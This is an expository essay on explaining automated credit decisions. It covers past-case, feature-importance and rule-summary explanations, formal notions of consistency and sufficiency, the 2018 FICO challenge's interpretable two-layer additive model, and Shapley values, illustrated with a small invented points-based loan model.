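# Explaining individual automated decisions by past cases, important features and short summaries, and keeping the explanations consistent with the model

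## Three kinds of explanation for one decision, and what consistency means

An explanation of an automated decision is an account of why a computer model decided one person's case as it did. Much of the work on these explanations concerns consumer credit. Lenders have long scored applicants by formula, and United States law requires a creditor who rejects an applicant to state the principal reasons (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

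Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan. The model that makes this decision, and makes it for every other applicant as well, is the global model. The word "global" sets it apart from an explanation made for one person. Some global models are interpretable, which means that a person can read the whole calculation and follow it from the application form to the verdict; a table of points on a sheet of paper would qualify. A black box is a model whose calculation is too complex to follow, or one that its owner keeps secret. For the applicant the two come to much the same thing. Any explanation of a black box has to come from a separate procedure that somebody runs after training, and the result is a post-hoc explanation. (Nothing prevents anyone from running such a procedure on an interpretable model too, and some of the explanations below come about that way.)

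Post-hoc explanations leave a gap between the stated reason and the calculation. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the notices that come with commercial credit scores. One notice tells a customer that it is good to keep credit usage under 30 per cent, and the lower the better. Another tells the same customer that having fewer than five open accounts can look risky. Both notices explain the same proprietary score, but she cannot work out from them how the score behaves, or whether she should open more accounts and borrow more or borrow less.

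The remedy that this group favours goes back to an entry in a 2018 challenge run by the credit-scoring company FICO. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes the entry, an interpretable model with three kinds of explanation. A case-based explanation returns past applicants who resemble the present one and received the same prediction from the model. An explanation by important features returns the few features that added most to the applicant's risk score. A summary-explanation returns a short rule that covers the applicant, along with the number of past applicants who fit the rule and received the same prediction. One rule covers 700 people with a poor risk estimate from an outside source and heavy use of their revolving credit, and the model predicts a high risk of default for all of them. The group prefers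 the word "summary" because the rule describes a pattern in the model's predictions and does not try to reproduce the calculation.

Chen and colleagues describe all three kinds of explanation as simpler than the global model but consistent with it. "Consistent" can mean several things, and an explanation that is consistent in one sense may well be inconsistent in another.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

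An invented lender can show the differences with sums that anyone can redo. Its entire global model adds up an applicant's risk points, and the lender refuses anyone with 4 or more. Applicants get 3 points for high credit use (U), 2 for a short credit history (H), 2 for a recent missed payment, or delinquency (D), and 1 for many recent credit inquiries (I).

| Applicant | Risk features | Points | Decision |
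|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | U, H, I | 6 | refused |
| P1 | U, H | 5 | refused |
| P2 | U, D | 5 | refused |
| P3 | U | 3 | approved |
| P4 | H, D | 4 | refused |
| P5 | D, I | 3 | approved |
| P6 | U, I | 4 | refused |
| P7 | none | 0 | approved |
| P8 (arrives later) | H, I | 3 | approved |

When Ana asks for an explanation, the past record consists of P1 to P7, and P8 applies only afterwards. Ana, P1 and P4 are the only people in the table who rent their homes, and renting earns no points.

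An explanation by important features lists each feature's contribution to Ana's score: 3 points from U, 2 from H and 1 from I. Contributions are measured from a baseline, here an applicant with no risk features and no points. A case-based explanation might show her P1 and P6, each of whom differs from her on a single scoring feature. Several summary-explanations cover her, including "short credit history, refuse" and "high credit use and short credit history, refuse". Researchers compare such rules by sparsity, how few conditions a rule uses, and by support, the number of past cases that satisfy it. The rule on history alone has one condition and a support of 2 (P1 and P4). Adding high credit use makes two conditions and cuts the support to 1.

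### Five things that consistency can mean

1. Relevance: applied to this person, the explanation gives the decision that the model made.
2. Global consistency: the model decided no past case that satisfies the explanation's conditions differently.
3. Sufficiency: the conditions guarantee the decision for every possible input, including people who have never applied.
4. Faithfulness: the explanation reports what the model in fact calculated.
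5. Coherence: explanations for different people, or of different kinds, do not conflict.

For rules, relevance and global consistency have exact definitions. Write h(x) for the model's decision on applicant x, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval. A rule has a set of conditions and an outcome a. Let r(x) equal a if x meets all the conditions, and 1 − a otherwise. If xₑ is the person who wants the explanation, Chen and colleagues require:

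- relevance: r(xₑ) = h(xₑ);
- global consistency: there is no past applicant xᵢ with h(xᵢ) = 1 − h(xₑ) and r(xᵢ) = h(xₑ).

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), whose paper *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models* is the source of these rules, also require r to belong to a class of models that people can understand. Global consistency applies only to the cases a rule covers. The model refused P2 and P6, neither of whom has a short credit history, but this does not count against the rule "short credit history, refuse", which does not cover them.

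The rule "high credit use, refuse" is relevant to Ana, who has high credit use and was refused, but it is not globally consistent, because the model approved P3, who also has high credit use. The 2018 FICO entry describes the same problem with the example of a lender that blames too many open accounts, although its model accepted someone else with just as many. Rudin and Shaposhnik expect such contradictions to reduce customers' trust over time. This is plausible, but they offer it as a reason for their definition, not as a finding.

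#### From past cases to all possible cases

The rule "short credit history, refuse" was globally consistent when Ana received it, because the model had refused both past applicants with short histories, P1 and P4. P8 then applies with a short history and many inquiries, scores 3 and gets the loan, which shows that the rule was never sufficient. The four scoring features allow sixteen combinations and the past record contains only seven, so the other nine could include a counterexample.

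It is easy to mistake a rule that holds on past data for one that always holds. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) credits Rudin and colleagues with the idea of a rule under which the model always produces the bad outcome, but their formal condition covers only past data.

Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, put both properties into one definition. A set of conditions E, all true of person x, is a weak abductive explanation if every y in a collection D that satisfies E gets the same decision as x. This property is global consistency when D is the past record, and sufficiency when D contains every possible input. *The Explanation Game* (2025) likewise treats explanations computed from a sample as rigorous relative to that sample, and as identical to explanations over the whole input space when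 the sample covers that space. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls explanations model-aware if they come from a logical representation of the model, and model-agnostic if they come from a sample of its behaviour.

The reason to check an explanation only against recorded cases is mostly computing time. According to Amgoud and colleagues, checking conditions against a sample takes time proportional to the number of cases times the number of features, whatever the model. Checking them against all possible inputs is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For a points table, though, checking all possible inputs only requires addition. High credit use and a short history make 5 points whatever else is true of the applicant, so this pair is sufficient for refusal. High credit use and many inquiries make 4, which is also enough. An interpretable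 model can thus allow guarantees that would be slow or impossible to establish for a black box.

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) points out that a guarantee of sufficiency depends on how one treats the features the explanation leaves out, and that no single treatment captures everything about a model. For example, "short credit history" is not sufficient for the refusal if the other features may take any values, as P8 shows. It is sufficient if they may take only combinations from the past record. If they are all set to the baseline, it is not sufficient, because the applicant then has 2 points and gets the loan.

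The other refinement, in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026), extends the guarantee from the model's decision to its confidence in that decision, using thresholds based on the score of the case being explained. If we use points to represent confidence, "high credit use and many inquiries" guarantees Ana only 4 points, the minimum for refusal. She scored 6. To guarantee 5 points, the explanation must include high credit use and short history, and to guarantee 6 it must include all three of her risk features.

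#### Reporting the calculation

None of the properties so far requires the model to use the features in the explanation. "Rents, refuse" is relevant to Ana, and no past case contradicts it, since the model refused both P1 and P4. Its support is 2, as high as that of the rule on credit history. Yet renting earns no points and played no part in any of these refusals. Rudin and Shaposhnik note that a summary about length of credit history is true whether or not the model uses that variable. This is the main reason they changed the name from "explanation" to "summary-explanation".

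An explanation can mislead even when its conditions are sufficient for the decision. "Rents, has high credit use and has a short history" guarantees refusal, but high credit use and a short history together already guarantee it. A reader would get a false idea of how renting affects the decision.

An explanation can also be true of one decision but false as a general rule. "High credit use added more to your score than anything else" is faithful for Ana, but P3 is a counterexample if someone reads it as a rule. The 2018 entry adds a milder defect, in which the reasons given are true but incomplete. Ana's explanation would be incomplete if the lender mentioned her high credit use and many inquiries but left out the 2 points for her short history.

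Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness, as most researchers use the word, is an incomplete requirement. An explanation can be accurate only with respect to a specific claim about the model, and a list of features alone does not specify that claim. Suppose the lender gives Ana the single feature "high credit use". This could mean that the decision depended on high credit use, which is true, because without those 3 points she would have 3 left and get the loan. It could also mean that high credit use was enough to produce the decision, which is false, because it adds only 3 points, and she would get the loan with that total.

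Their paper rewrites eight published measures in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the responses into one number. For three of these measures, they prove that any two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. So if a lender reports that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness", we learn little unless we know which measure the lender used. They propose justifying each of the three choices by the explanation's purpose, which seems right, though it means that no single number will suit every use. All eight measures use only the model's scores on chosen inputs. If the model is a points table, we can instead compare the explanation directly with the calculation.

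#### Explanations that collide

Two explanations can each fit every past case and still contradict each other. Suppose the lender told P4 "short credit history, refuse" and told P5 "many inquiries but no high credit use, approve". None of P1 to P7 contradicts either rule, but P8 meets the conditions of both and so has reason to expect both refusal and approval.

Amgoud and colleagues define coherence to rule this out. If two people received different decisions, no possible person may fit both explanations. They illustrate this with a dataset of 101 zoo animals. "Gives milk" explains why an antelope counts as a mammal, and "has feathers" explains why a crow counts as a bird. No animal in the data has both features, but the two conditions are compatible, and an animal that met both would have to count as both a mammal and a bird.

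They also prove that no method that works from a sample can give everyone an explanation in terms of their own features, leave out every condition that the sample does not require, and remain coherent. One way to avoid the conflict is to keep only those explanations that clash with no other valid one. For the antelope, that produced an explanation with 14 of the 16 features, which is almost a full description of the animal. Another is to fit a decision tree that agrees with the model on the entire sample and explain the tree. The explanations are then coherent, but they describe the tree, which may disagree with the model on the next applicant.

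Access to the model helps the lender keep explanations consistent. Sufficient explanations for opposite decisions can never both fit the same person, because the model would have to both refuse and approve that person. The lender could tell P4 "short history and a recent delinquency", which always gives at least 4 points, and tell P5 "neither high credit use nor a short history", which allows at most 3. P4's explanation is now one condition longer than the past record required.

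Different kinds of explanation can also conflict. Ana's list of contributions puts high credit use first, but her shortest summary-explanation mentions only credit history, and P6, one of her similar cases, does not have a short history. Each statement is correct on its own terms, but Ana could fairly ask which of them is the reason. Chen and colleagues reduce the problem by picking similar cases only from people who satisfy the summary-explanation. Ana would then see P1 and P4 but not P6. However, P4 does not have high credit use, so it still would not match the top of her list.

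### Measuring consistency by degrees

So far each property either holds or fails. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turn two of them into probabilities. Their set-up has a model f, an explainer e that assigns an explanation e(x) to each person x, and a distribution μ of the people who turn up in practice. They then define, for a person x:

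- local consistency: the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ is a random person from μ who receives the same explanation as x;
- local sufficiency: the probability that f(x′) = f(x) when x′ is a random person from μ to whom x's explanation applies, whatever explanation x′ receives.

Their example is a program that identifies landscapes from photographs. If it justifies "savannah" by "contains a zebra", consistency concerns the other pictures given that explanation, while sufficiency concerns every picture with a zebra in it, including one the program explains by "contains a baobab tree".

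Consistency and sufficiency give different results on the loan data. Suppose the explainer names each person's highest-scoring feature, using history to break P4's tie and "no risk points" for P7, and suppose μ gives P1 to P7 equal probability. P1, P2, P3 and P6 all receive "high credit use", and the model refused all of them except P3, so local consistency is 3/4 for P1 and 1/4 for P3. Only P5 receives "recent delinquency", so P5's local consistency is 1. But P2 and P4 also have a recent delinquency, and the model refused them while approving P5, so P5's local sufficiency is 1/3. Averaged over all seven people, consistency is about 0.79 and sufficiency about 0.69.

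Dasgupta and colleagues call the first of these averages "global consistency", but Rudin and Shaposhnik use that term differently. Rudin and Shaposhnik's all-or-nothing condition corresponds to a local sufficiency of exactly 1, with μ restricted to past cases. Later writers have mixed the terms further. For example, *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes the measure based on people with the same explanation and classifies it as "sufficiency".

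How the measures apply depends on the kind of explanation. A rule states whom it covers, so anyone can check whether it applies to a given person. A full list of contributions is perfectly consistent if the contributions always add up to the score minus a fixed constant, because two people with identical lists then have identical scores. Dasgupta and colleagues use this argument to show that SHAP, a widely used post-hoc method, is perfectly consistent, unlike the related method LIME. For similar cases, it is harder to define whom the explanation covers. A past case could apply to everyone for whom it is the nearest match, but an applicant cannot check this without seeing all the other cases. It could instead apply to everyone within a set distance, which is easy to check but requires somebody to choose the distance.

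Neither measure assesses how the model calculates its decisions, despite the word "faithfulness" in the paper's title. An explainer that told P1 and P4 "you rent" would score a perfect 1 for both of them on the past record. An explainer that repeated each applicant's whole form back to them would also score 1, provided the model always treats identical forms alike.

That last explainer also creates a practical problem. Estimating the measures for a system whose workings are unknown requires several people with the same explanation, so if every explanation is unique there is nothing to compare. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that in such a case no finite sample can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 0.5. Their own estimator is conservative and counts a unique explanation as 0. On a sentiment model for film reviews, it gave a consistency of 0.69 for highlighting the word with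 the largest weight in the model, 0.37 for highlighting the first word of the review, and 0.0 for highlighting every word, although the true value for the last is 1. The number of cases needed grows with the number of distinct explanations. A small sample was enough for a decision tree with 64 end points, but for one with 2,048 it took 4,300 records to bring the estimate up to 0.9, when the true value was again 1. Short rules that many people share are therefore easier to audit as well as to read.

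The scores also depend on the population, not only on the explainer. When the same researchers split a census dataset into two groups with different shares of high earners, the most consistent explanation method differed between the groups. They advise against using an explainer on a population it hasn't been tested on. In the loan example, even one new applicant can change the scores. Before P8 applies, the explanation "short credit history" has a local consistency and a local sufficiency of 1 for P4. After P8 is approved with the same explanation, P4's consistency falls to 1/2 and its sufficiency to 2/3.

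## A credit-risk model that can be read in full

FICO announced its Explainable Machine Learning Challenge in December 2017, with Google and five universities as partners. Quartz's *FICO is running a competition with Google* reported that companies like FICO had made little use of newer machine-learning methods because regulators and customers expect a reason for every credit score. In a release the next spring, FICO (2018) said the challenge aimed to help eliminate the "black box" nature of artificial intelligence.

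Accounts differ on whether entrants had to build a black box. Chen and colleagues recall that the instructions were to create a black box and explain it. But the organisers, in a description reproduced by the dataset repository OpenML, asked for "models with both high accuracy and explainability" and did not say that the model must be opaque. In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues put it more carefully, writing that the guidelines called for explanations of a model, such as the importance of each variable, but not necessarily for a model that people could read. Most teams built a black box and explained it afterwards. The team led from Duke University instead submitted its interpretable model with the three kinds of explanation.

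### The home-equity data

The challenge data describe about 10,000 homeowners who applied for a home equity line of credit, which lets people borrow against the part of their home's value that they own outright. They asked for $5,000 to $150,000. Each record has 23 features from an anonymised credit report, such as the average age of the person's accounts. The model has to predict whether the person fell 90 days or more behind on payments in the 24 months after the account opened, as about half of them did.

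FICO also asked that predicted risk move in a sensible direction as certain features change. The data dictionary, partly reproduced in a tutorial for IBM's open-source toolkit AI Explainability 360, lists 12 features that should lower the risk as they rise, 6 that should raise it and 5 with no constraint. These constraints protect applicants only if the directions are right, and one looks wrong, because the dictionary lists risk as falling when the number of accounts ever 60 days overdue rises.

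### From a credit report to a probability

Chen and colleagues call their model a two-layer additive risk model. Building it starts with cutting each feature into ranges. They take one feature at a time and look for the threshold that best separates the people who defaulted from those who did not. Suppose that n₁ of n people fall below a threshold θ and n₂ do not, and that the shares who defaulted in the two groups are q₁ and q₂. They choose the θ that minimises

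E(θ) = (n₁/n)·H(q₁) + (n₂/n)·H(q₂), where H(q) = −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

H is the entropy of a group, which is highest when half its members default and zero when all or none do. Minimising E is the same as maximising the information gain, which is the drop in entropy from the split. Suppose half of 100 people defaulted, which gives an entropy of 1 with base-2 logarithms. A threshold that splits them into two groups of 50 with default rates of 80 and 20 per cent reduces the entropy to 0.72, while one that gives rates of 60 and 40 per cent reduces it only to 0.97, so the procedure chooses the first. It then searches for further thresholds within the resulting groups, much like growing a small decision tree on a single feature.

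Each threshold becomes a yes-or-no condition that can earn points. The feature called External Risk Estimate, a summary score from an outside source on which higher is better, has four thresholds:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| below 64 | +0.782 |
| below 71 | +0.748 |
| below 76 | +0.595 |
| below 81 | +0.768 |
| a value is present | −1.094 |

A person with an estimate of 33 meets all five conditions and gets 0.782 + 0.748 + 0.595 + 0.768 − 1.094 = 1.799 points. Someone with 68 misses the first condition and gets 1.017. Someone with 81 or above meets only the last condition and gets −1.094.

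Training may not give any of the four threshold conditions a negative number of points, so a lower estimate can add risk points but never remove them. The last row may be negative because everyone with a recorded value gets it, so it doesn't affect how the points change with the estimate. For features expected to raise the risk, the team reverses the inequalities, and for features with no expected direction it uses ordinary ranges and lets the points take any sign. Missing values have their own entries. A person with no credit-bureau record gets 1.094 points here, slightly more than someone with an estimate of 68.

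The team then sorted the 23 features by hand into ten groups, or subscales, of one to four related features. For instance, "Trade Open Time" combines the age of the oldest account, the age of the newest and the average age. Each subscale is a small model that predicts default from its own features alone:

rₖ(x) = σ(bₖ + Σ fₚ(xₚ)), summing over the features p in subscale k.

Here fₚ(xₚ) is the number of points the person gets for feature p, bₖ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the sigmoid function, which converts any total into a probability. External Risk Estimate has its own subscale. Without a constant, 1.799 points would mean a risk of 86 per cent. The team's display gives 81.9 per cent for what seems to be a person with that many points, which implies a constant of about −0.29.

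The second layer combines the ten probabilities into one:

r(x) = σ(b + Σ αₖ rₖ(x)), summing over the ten subscales.

The weights αₖ cannot be negative either, so a higher risk on any subscale never lowers the final risk. Chen and colleagues first fit each subscale as a separate logistic regression on the actual defaults, then fit the weights in the same way. They also tried optimising the subscales and the final model together, which gave almost identical results.

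The invented lender's model has only one layer, so high credit use always adds 3 points. In the two-layer model, the effect of a point depends on the other features in its subscale. One extra point raises a subscale from 50 to 73 per cent, but it raises a subscale already at 88 per cent only to 95. Readers can still inspect every step, but it is harder to say how much a feature counted.

### Accuracy on the challenge data

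Chen and colleagues compared their model with many others by ten-fold cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, trained on nine, tested on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen defaulter than to a randomly chosen non-defaulter. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. In the table, "step features" are the yes-or-no conditions described above, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten tests.

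| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model | 0.738 ± 0.020 | 0.806 ± 0.025 |
| Single-layer additive model | 0.736 ± 0.022 | 0.805 ± 0.024 |
| Logistic regression, step features | 0.731 ± 0.023 | 0.801 ± 0.028 |
| XGBoost, step features | 0.732 ± 0.022 | 0.800 ± 0.029 |
| Two-layer neural network, step features | 0.731 ± 0.020 | 0.800 ± 0.027 |
| XGBoost, original features | 0.709 ± 0.047 | 0.782 ± 0.042 |
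| Logistic regression, original features | 0.699 ± 0.044 | 0.771 ± 0.030 |
| Boolean rules | 0.711 ± 0.023 | 0.621 ± 0.042 |

XGBoost is a widely used program that adds up hundreds of small decision trees, which makes its models far too complex to read. The two-layer model leads it by 0.006, about a quarter of one standard deviation. That comparison does not quite settle whether the lead is real, because all the models were tested on the same ten test sets, and some sets were probably harder for every model. A paired test removes this shared variation by comparing two models set by set. Using one, the team found its model significantly better than single decision trees, random forests, boosted trees and some of the neural networks, but did not name XGBoost or logistic regression among them. Even these results call for some caution, because any two of the ten training sets share eight of their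 nine parts. The ten comparisons are therefore not independent, and the test is too likely to show a significant difference.

The experiment detected no loss of accuracy from making the model readable, but it does not show that the interpretable model beat XGBoost. The figures also give little reason to prefer two layers to one. The single-layer version, an ordinary points table like the invented lender's but longer, scores 0.805. The team argues for the second layer because people can make sense of ten small risk estimates more easily than one long sum, but accuracy figures can't test that claim.

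The step features matter more than the choice of model. They raise XGBoost from 0.782 to 0.800 and logistic regression from 0.771 to 0.801. XGBoost can already learn thresholds, so its gain suggests that a few well-chosen ones kept it from fitting noise, or perhaps that its original settings were not ideal. Either way, 0.800 is the fair figure to compare with 0.806.

The AUC reported for the Boolean rules, 0.621, doesn't seem to fit their accuracy of 0.711. These rules, which come from a method by Dash, Günlük and Wei, output only "good" or "bad". For a model with two outputs, the AUC is the average of the share of defaulters it catches and the share of reliable payers it passes. When half the people default, that average is almost the same as the accuracy, so the AUC should be about 0.71 unless the team scored the rules in some other way. The team's criticism would still hold at 0.71, because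 a yes-or-no rule cannot rank the applicants within each group and 0.71 is still well below 0.80.

Very simple rules are nearly as accurate as more complex models. The tutorial for AI Explainability 360 fits a rule with two features, which predicts default for people with an External Risk Estimate of 72 or less and raises the cut-off to 75 for those with 17 or fewer satisfactory accounts. The rule is right for 69.7 per cent of the test cases. The tutorial's additive model, which uses 14 of the original features, reaches 72.6 per cent and is more accurate than the tutorial's own neural network. These results come from a single split of the data, so they are not strictly comparable with the table, but they give additive models support from outside the Duke-led team.

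The two-feature rule also shows how heavily prediction depends on External Risk Estimate. This input, one of the model's most informative, is a score calculated by someone else, and the dictionary describes it only as a "consolidated version of risk markers". Reading the full model therefore shows an applicant that an estimate of 33 gave her 1.799 points, but not why her estimate was 33.

These results may also not apply to other borrowers. Chen and colleagues assume that somebody had already screened the applicants as being at risk of default, by a rule that did not come with the data. The model and the models it was compared with may each rank the general public more or less accurately than they rank these applicants, so the gap between them could change. The target requires an open account, so the data contain no outcomes for people lenders turned away. Because the ten parts are random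 samples of the same records, the experiment does not test the model on later borrowers or in a different economy. The team did run a second check on 1,000 German applicants, where using more than two subscales tended to cause overfitting.

### Where the accuracy gap stands in 2026

In their 2018 paper, Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. They argue that most algorithms perform about equally well when every feature is already meaningful on its own, because the algorithms don't need to construct better features from raw data. Newer evidence only partly supports this.

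*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults. The newest were tabular foundation models, neural networks that their developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, most of them synthetic. The lender gives the network past cases with their outcomes, and it predicts new cases without further training. The best of these models, TabPFN-3, had a mean AUC of 0.764, against 0.750 for CatBoost, the strongest conventional method and a relative of XGBoost. Out of 1,000 pairs of one defaulter and one non-defaulter, TabPFN-3 would correctly rate the defaulter as riskier in about 14 more pairs than CatBoost would. The gap is small but fairly consistent, with foundation models getting the best score in 57 of 70 tests.

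Plain logistic regression, the readable model in this benchmark that lenders know best, does worse. In a side experiment on six large datasets, Baesens and colleagues removed defaulters to test how well the methods work when defaults are rare. With 15 per cent defaulting, TabPFN-3 had an AUC of 0.783, CatBoost 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. TabPFN-3's lead of 0.067 over logistic regression is hard to dismiss. With 0.25 per cent defaulting, TabPFN-3 still led with 0.718, but logistic regression (0.689) was slightly ahead of CatBoost (0.683).

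However, the benchmark does not measure the gap between black boxes and the best interpretable models, because it includes no additive model with steps or curves. On the FICO data, which the benchmark does not use, step features alone improved logistic regression by 0.030. A better readable model might well recover part of the 0.067 gap, though how much is unknown. Lenders that need probabilities as well as a ranking face another problem. TabPFN-3 underestimated the average default rate on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 percentage points on average, while logistic regression was off by only 0.08 points. Baesens and colleagues note that lenders can correct such errors in a separate step.

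Work on other kinds of tables suggests where readable models are likely to fall behind. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on combinations of many features, but stay competitive with neural networks on tables, especially small ones. *XNNTab* (2025) tests a neural network designed to be interpretable, which performed slightly worse than XGBoost on one dataset, matched it on two, and did no better than logistic regression on a fourth. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable models on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions such as loan default.

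Some of the most accurate additive models may not be readable in practice. A common way to improve additive models is to add a term for each important pair of features, which can be drawn as a contour map. Koike (2026) objects in *BAM* that these maps are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge, and proposes allowing only one simple shape per pair. On six benchmarks, this approach matched ordinary additive models and came close to the more elaborate ones, so requiring readable maps still seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

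On credit data, the best black boxes now perform slightly better than conventional complex models and better still than plain logistic regression. It is unknown how much, if at all, they outperform a carefully built additive model, and in 2018 nobody could find such an advantage on the FICO data.

### How the judges scored the entries

The challenge had two evaluations, and entrants did not know the criteria for either in advance. According to Chen and colleagues, judges in the organisers' evaluation received partial explanations for four applicants and had to infer the model's prediction for each. FICO says in its announcement of the results that the score reflected how useful the explanations were to a data scientist who could not see the model's prediction, and how long they took to go through. A team from IBM Research came first and one from New York University second, according to NYU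 Tandon's *Summer Undergraduate Research Students Score Big in the FICO Challenge*.

This procedure tested whether people could quickly work out the model's output from an explanation. That is a useful quality in an explanation, but testing for it favoured short rules over a sum of ten risk estimates, and the judges could not use the interactive displays that some teams had built to make longer calculations manageable. The procedure also did not test fidelity, which is how well an explanation represents the model it explains. A simple explanation that matched its black-box model poorly could still have scored well, because the judges saw only four cases and could not check how well the explanation matched the model in general.

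FICO carried out the second evaluation itself and ranked the Duke-led entry first, which earned the team the FICO Recognition Award. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that FICO preferred an interpretable model to black boxes. That may be right, but they also say they have no details of how FICO judged the entries, so FICO could have been rewarding the display, the summary rules or the accuracy.

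## Explaining by the most important features

To explain a decision by its most important features, one has to divide the model's score among them and rank the parts. The division is easiest for an additive model, which calculates its score as a constant plus one number for each feature:

f(x) = c + g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + gₙ(xₙ).

Each gⱼ(xⱼ) depends on feature j alone. The invented lender's points table has this form, and so does the single-layer credit-risk model before its last step turns the total into a probability. Explaining Ana's 6 points requires no estimation, because the lender calculates the score by adding the points for each feature. But those points alone don't determine which feature mattered most.

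### The choice of baseline

Raw points depend on where the lender puts zero. Suppose it rewrote its table to give 1 point for a short history, take 1 away for a long one, and add 1 to everybody's total. Every applicant's score would stay the same, but Ana's history would account for 1 point instead of 2, the same as her inquiries.

Measuring against a group of people removes this arbitrariness. A feature's contribution is gⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of gⱼ over the group. Four of the seven past applicants have high credit use, so the average for credit use is 3 × 4/7 = 1.71 points, and Ana's contribution is 3 − 1.71 = 1.29. Two of the seven have a short history, so the average for history is 0.57 and her contribution from it is 1.43.

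| Ana's feature | Raw points | Against P1–P7 | Against P1–P8 | Against those approved among P1–P7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High credit use | 3 | 1.29 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 1.43 | 1.25 | 2.00 |
| No recent delinquency | 0 | −0.86 | −0.75 | −0.67 |
| Many inquiries | 1 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Total | 6 | 2.57 | 2.63 | 4.00 |

Each total is the difference between Ana's score and the group's average. Against the seven past applicants, credit history comes first, even though it earns fewer points than credit use, because high credit use is common in that group and a short history is rare. When P8, who has a short history and ordinary credit use, joins the group, the two features switch back, although Ana's form and the model haven't changed.

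All four columns are exact, so faithfulness does not help us choose between them. The raw points show why her score isn't zero, and the comparison with everybody shows what is unusual about her. The comparison with approved applicants is probably closest to what a refused person wants to know, and there the two leading features tie. A lender that reports a "main reason" without stating a baseline has still chosen one. If it also updates the comparison group with every new application, two people with identical forms can get different main reasons a week apart. Fixing the group in advance avoids this.

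A group baseline also shows the contribution of features that add no raw points. Ana gets no points for delinquency because her recent record is clean, and this puts her 0.86 points below the average applicant.

### Shapley values

Most black boxes have no gⱼ to read off. The usual substitute is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to share a group's gains among its members. Here the members are the features. Let v(S) be the average score we get if the features in a set S keep the applicant's values while the other features take the values of people in the baseline group. The Shapley value of feature i is

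φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

summing over every set S that leaves out i. The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Imagine switching the features from the group's values to the applicant's, one at a time, in some order. Feature i changes the average score by some amount when its turn comes, and φᵢ is the mean of that amount over all possible orders. (The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.) Every order starts at the group's average and ends at the applicant's score, so the Shapley values always add up to the difference.

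In an additive model the order makes no difference. The average score splits into one piece per feature:

v(S) = c + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) for the features in S + Σ (average of gⱼ) for the rest.

Adding feature i to S changes its own piece from the average of gᵢ to gᵢ(xᵢ) and leaves every other piece unchanged. Therefore v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) = gᵢ(xᵢ) − (average of gᵢ) for every S, and the mean of these differences has the same value. For Ana, adding her short history first raises the average from 3.43 to 4.86, and adding it after her credit use raises it from 4.71 to 6.14. Both increases are 1.43, the figure in the table.

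Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove a general version of this result, which holds however strongly the features depend on each other. To check it on standard software, they trained an additive model on census data about travel and ran Kernel SHAP, a program that approximates Shapley values, without giving it the model's formula. The values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature. This is reassuring about the program, but it also means that a lender with an additive model can simply subtract an average instead of running it.

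### Why the split becomes a convention

The lender's points are additive, but its decision is not, because of the cut-off at 4. Unlike an applicant with no risk features, P1 has high credit use, which adds 3 points, and a short history, which adds 2. Neither feature alone leads to refusal, but the two together do. An effect that comes from a combination of features, and not from any one of them separately, is called an interaction.

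If we switch on credit use first, the decision doesn't change until we add the short history, which then gets full responsibility for the refusal. In the other order, credit use gets full responsibility. Shapley's average gives each feature one half. One can defend this split as even-handed, but it comes from choosing to count all orders the same, and nothing in the lender's calculation favours one half over any other fraction.

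The Shapley values for Ana's own refusal are stranger. The lender refuses her if it counts her high credit use and at least one of her other two risk features. If the three features are added one at a time, there are six possible orders. Adding credit use triggers the refusal in four of them, adding history in one, and adding inquiries in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Her history adds twice as many points as her inquiries but has the same Shapley value, since either is enough for a refusal when combined with high credit use. A lender that wants to name important features therefore has to decide whether it is explaining the score or the refusal, and I know of no mathematical reason to prefer one.

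Bordt and von Luxburg give the general rule. Any model's score can be written as a sum of single-feature effects fᵢ, pair effects fᵢⱼ, effects of triples and so on, and the Shapley value shares each of them equally among the features involved:

φᵢ = fᵢ + ½ Σ fᵢⱼ + ⅓ Σ fᵢⱼₖ + …

Reducing a feature's effects to a single value loses information. The value does not show whether the feature acted alone or in combination with others, and it can be zero when the feature takes part in several interactions whose effects cancel.

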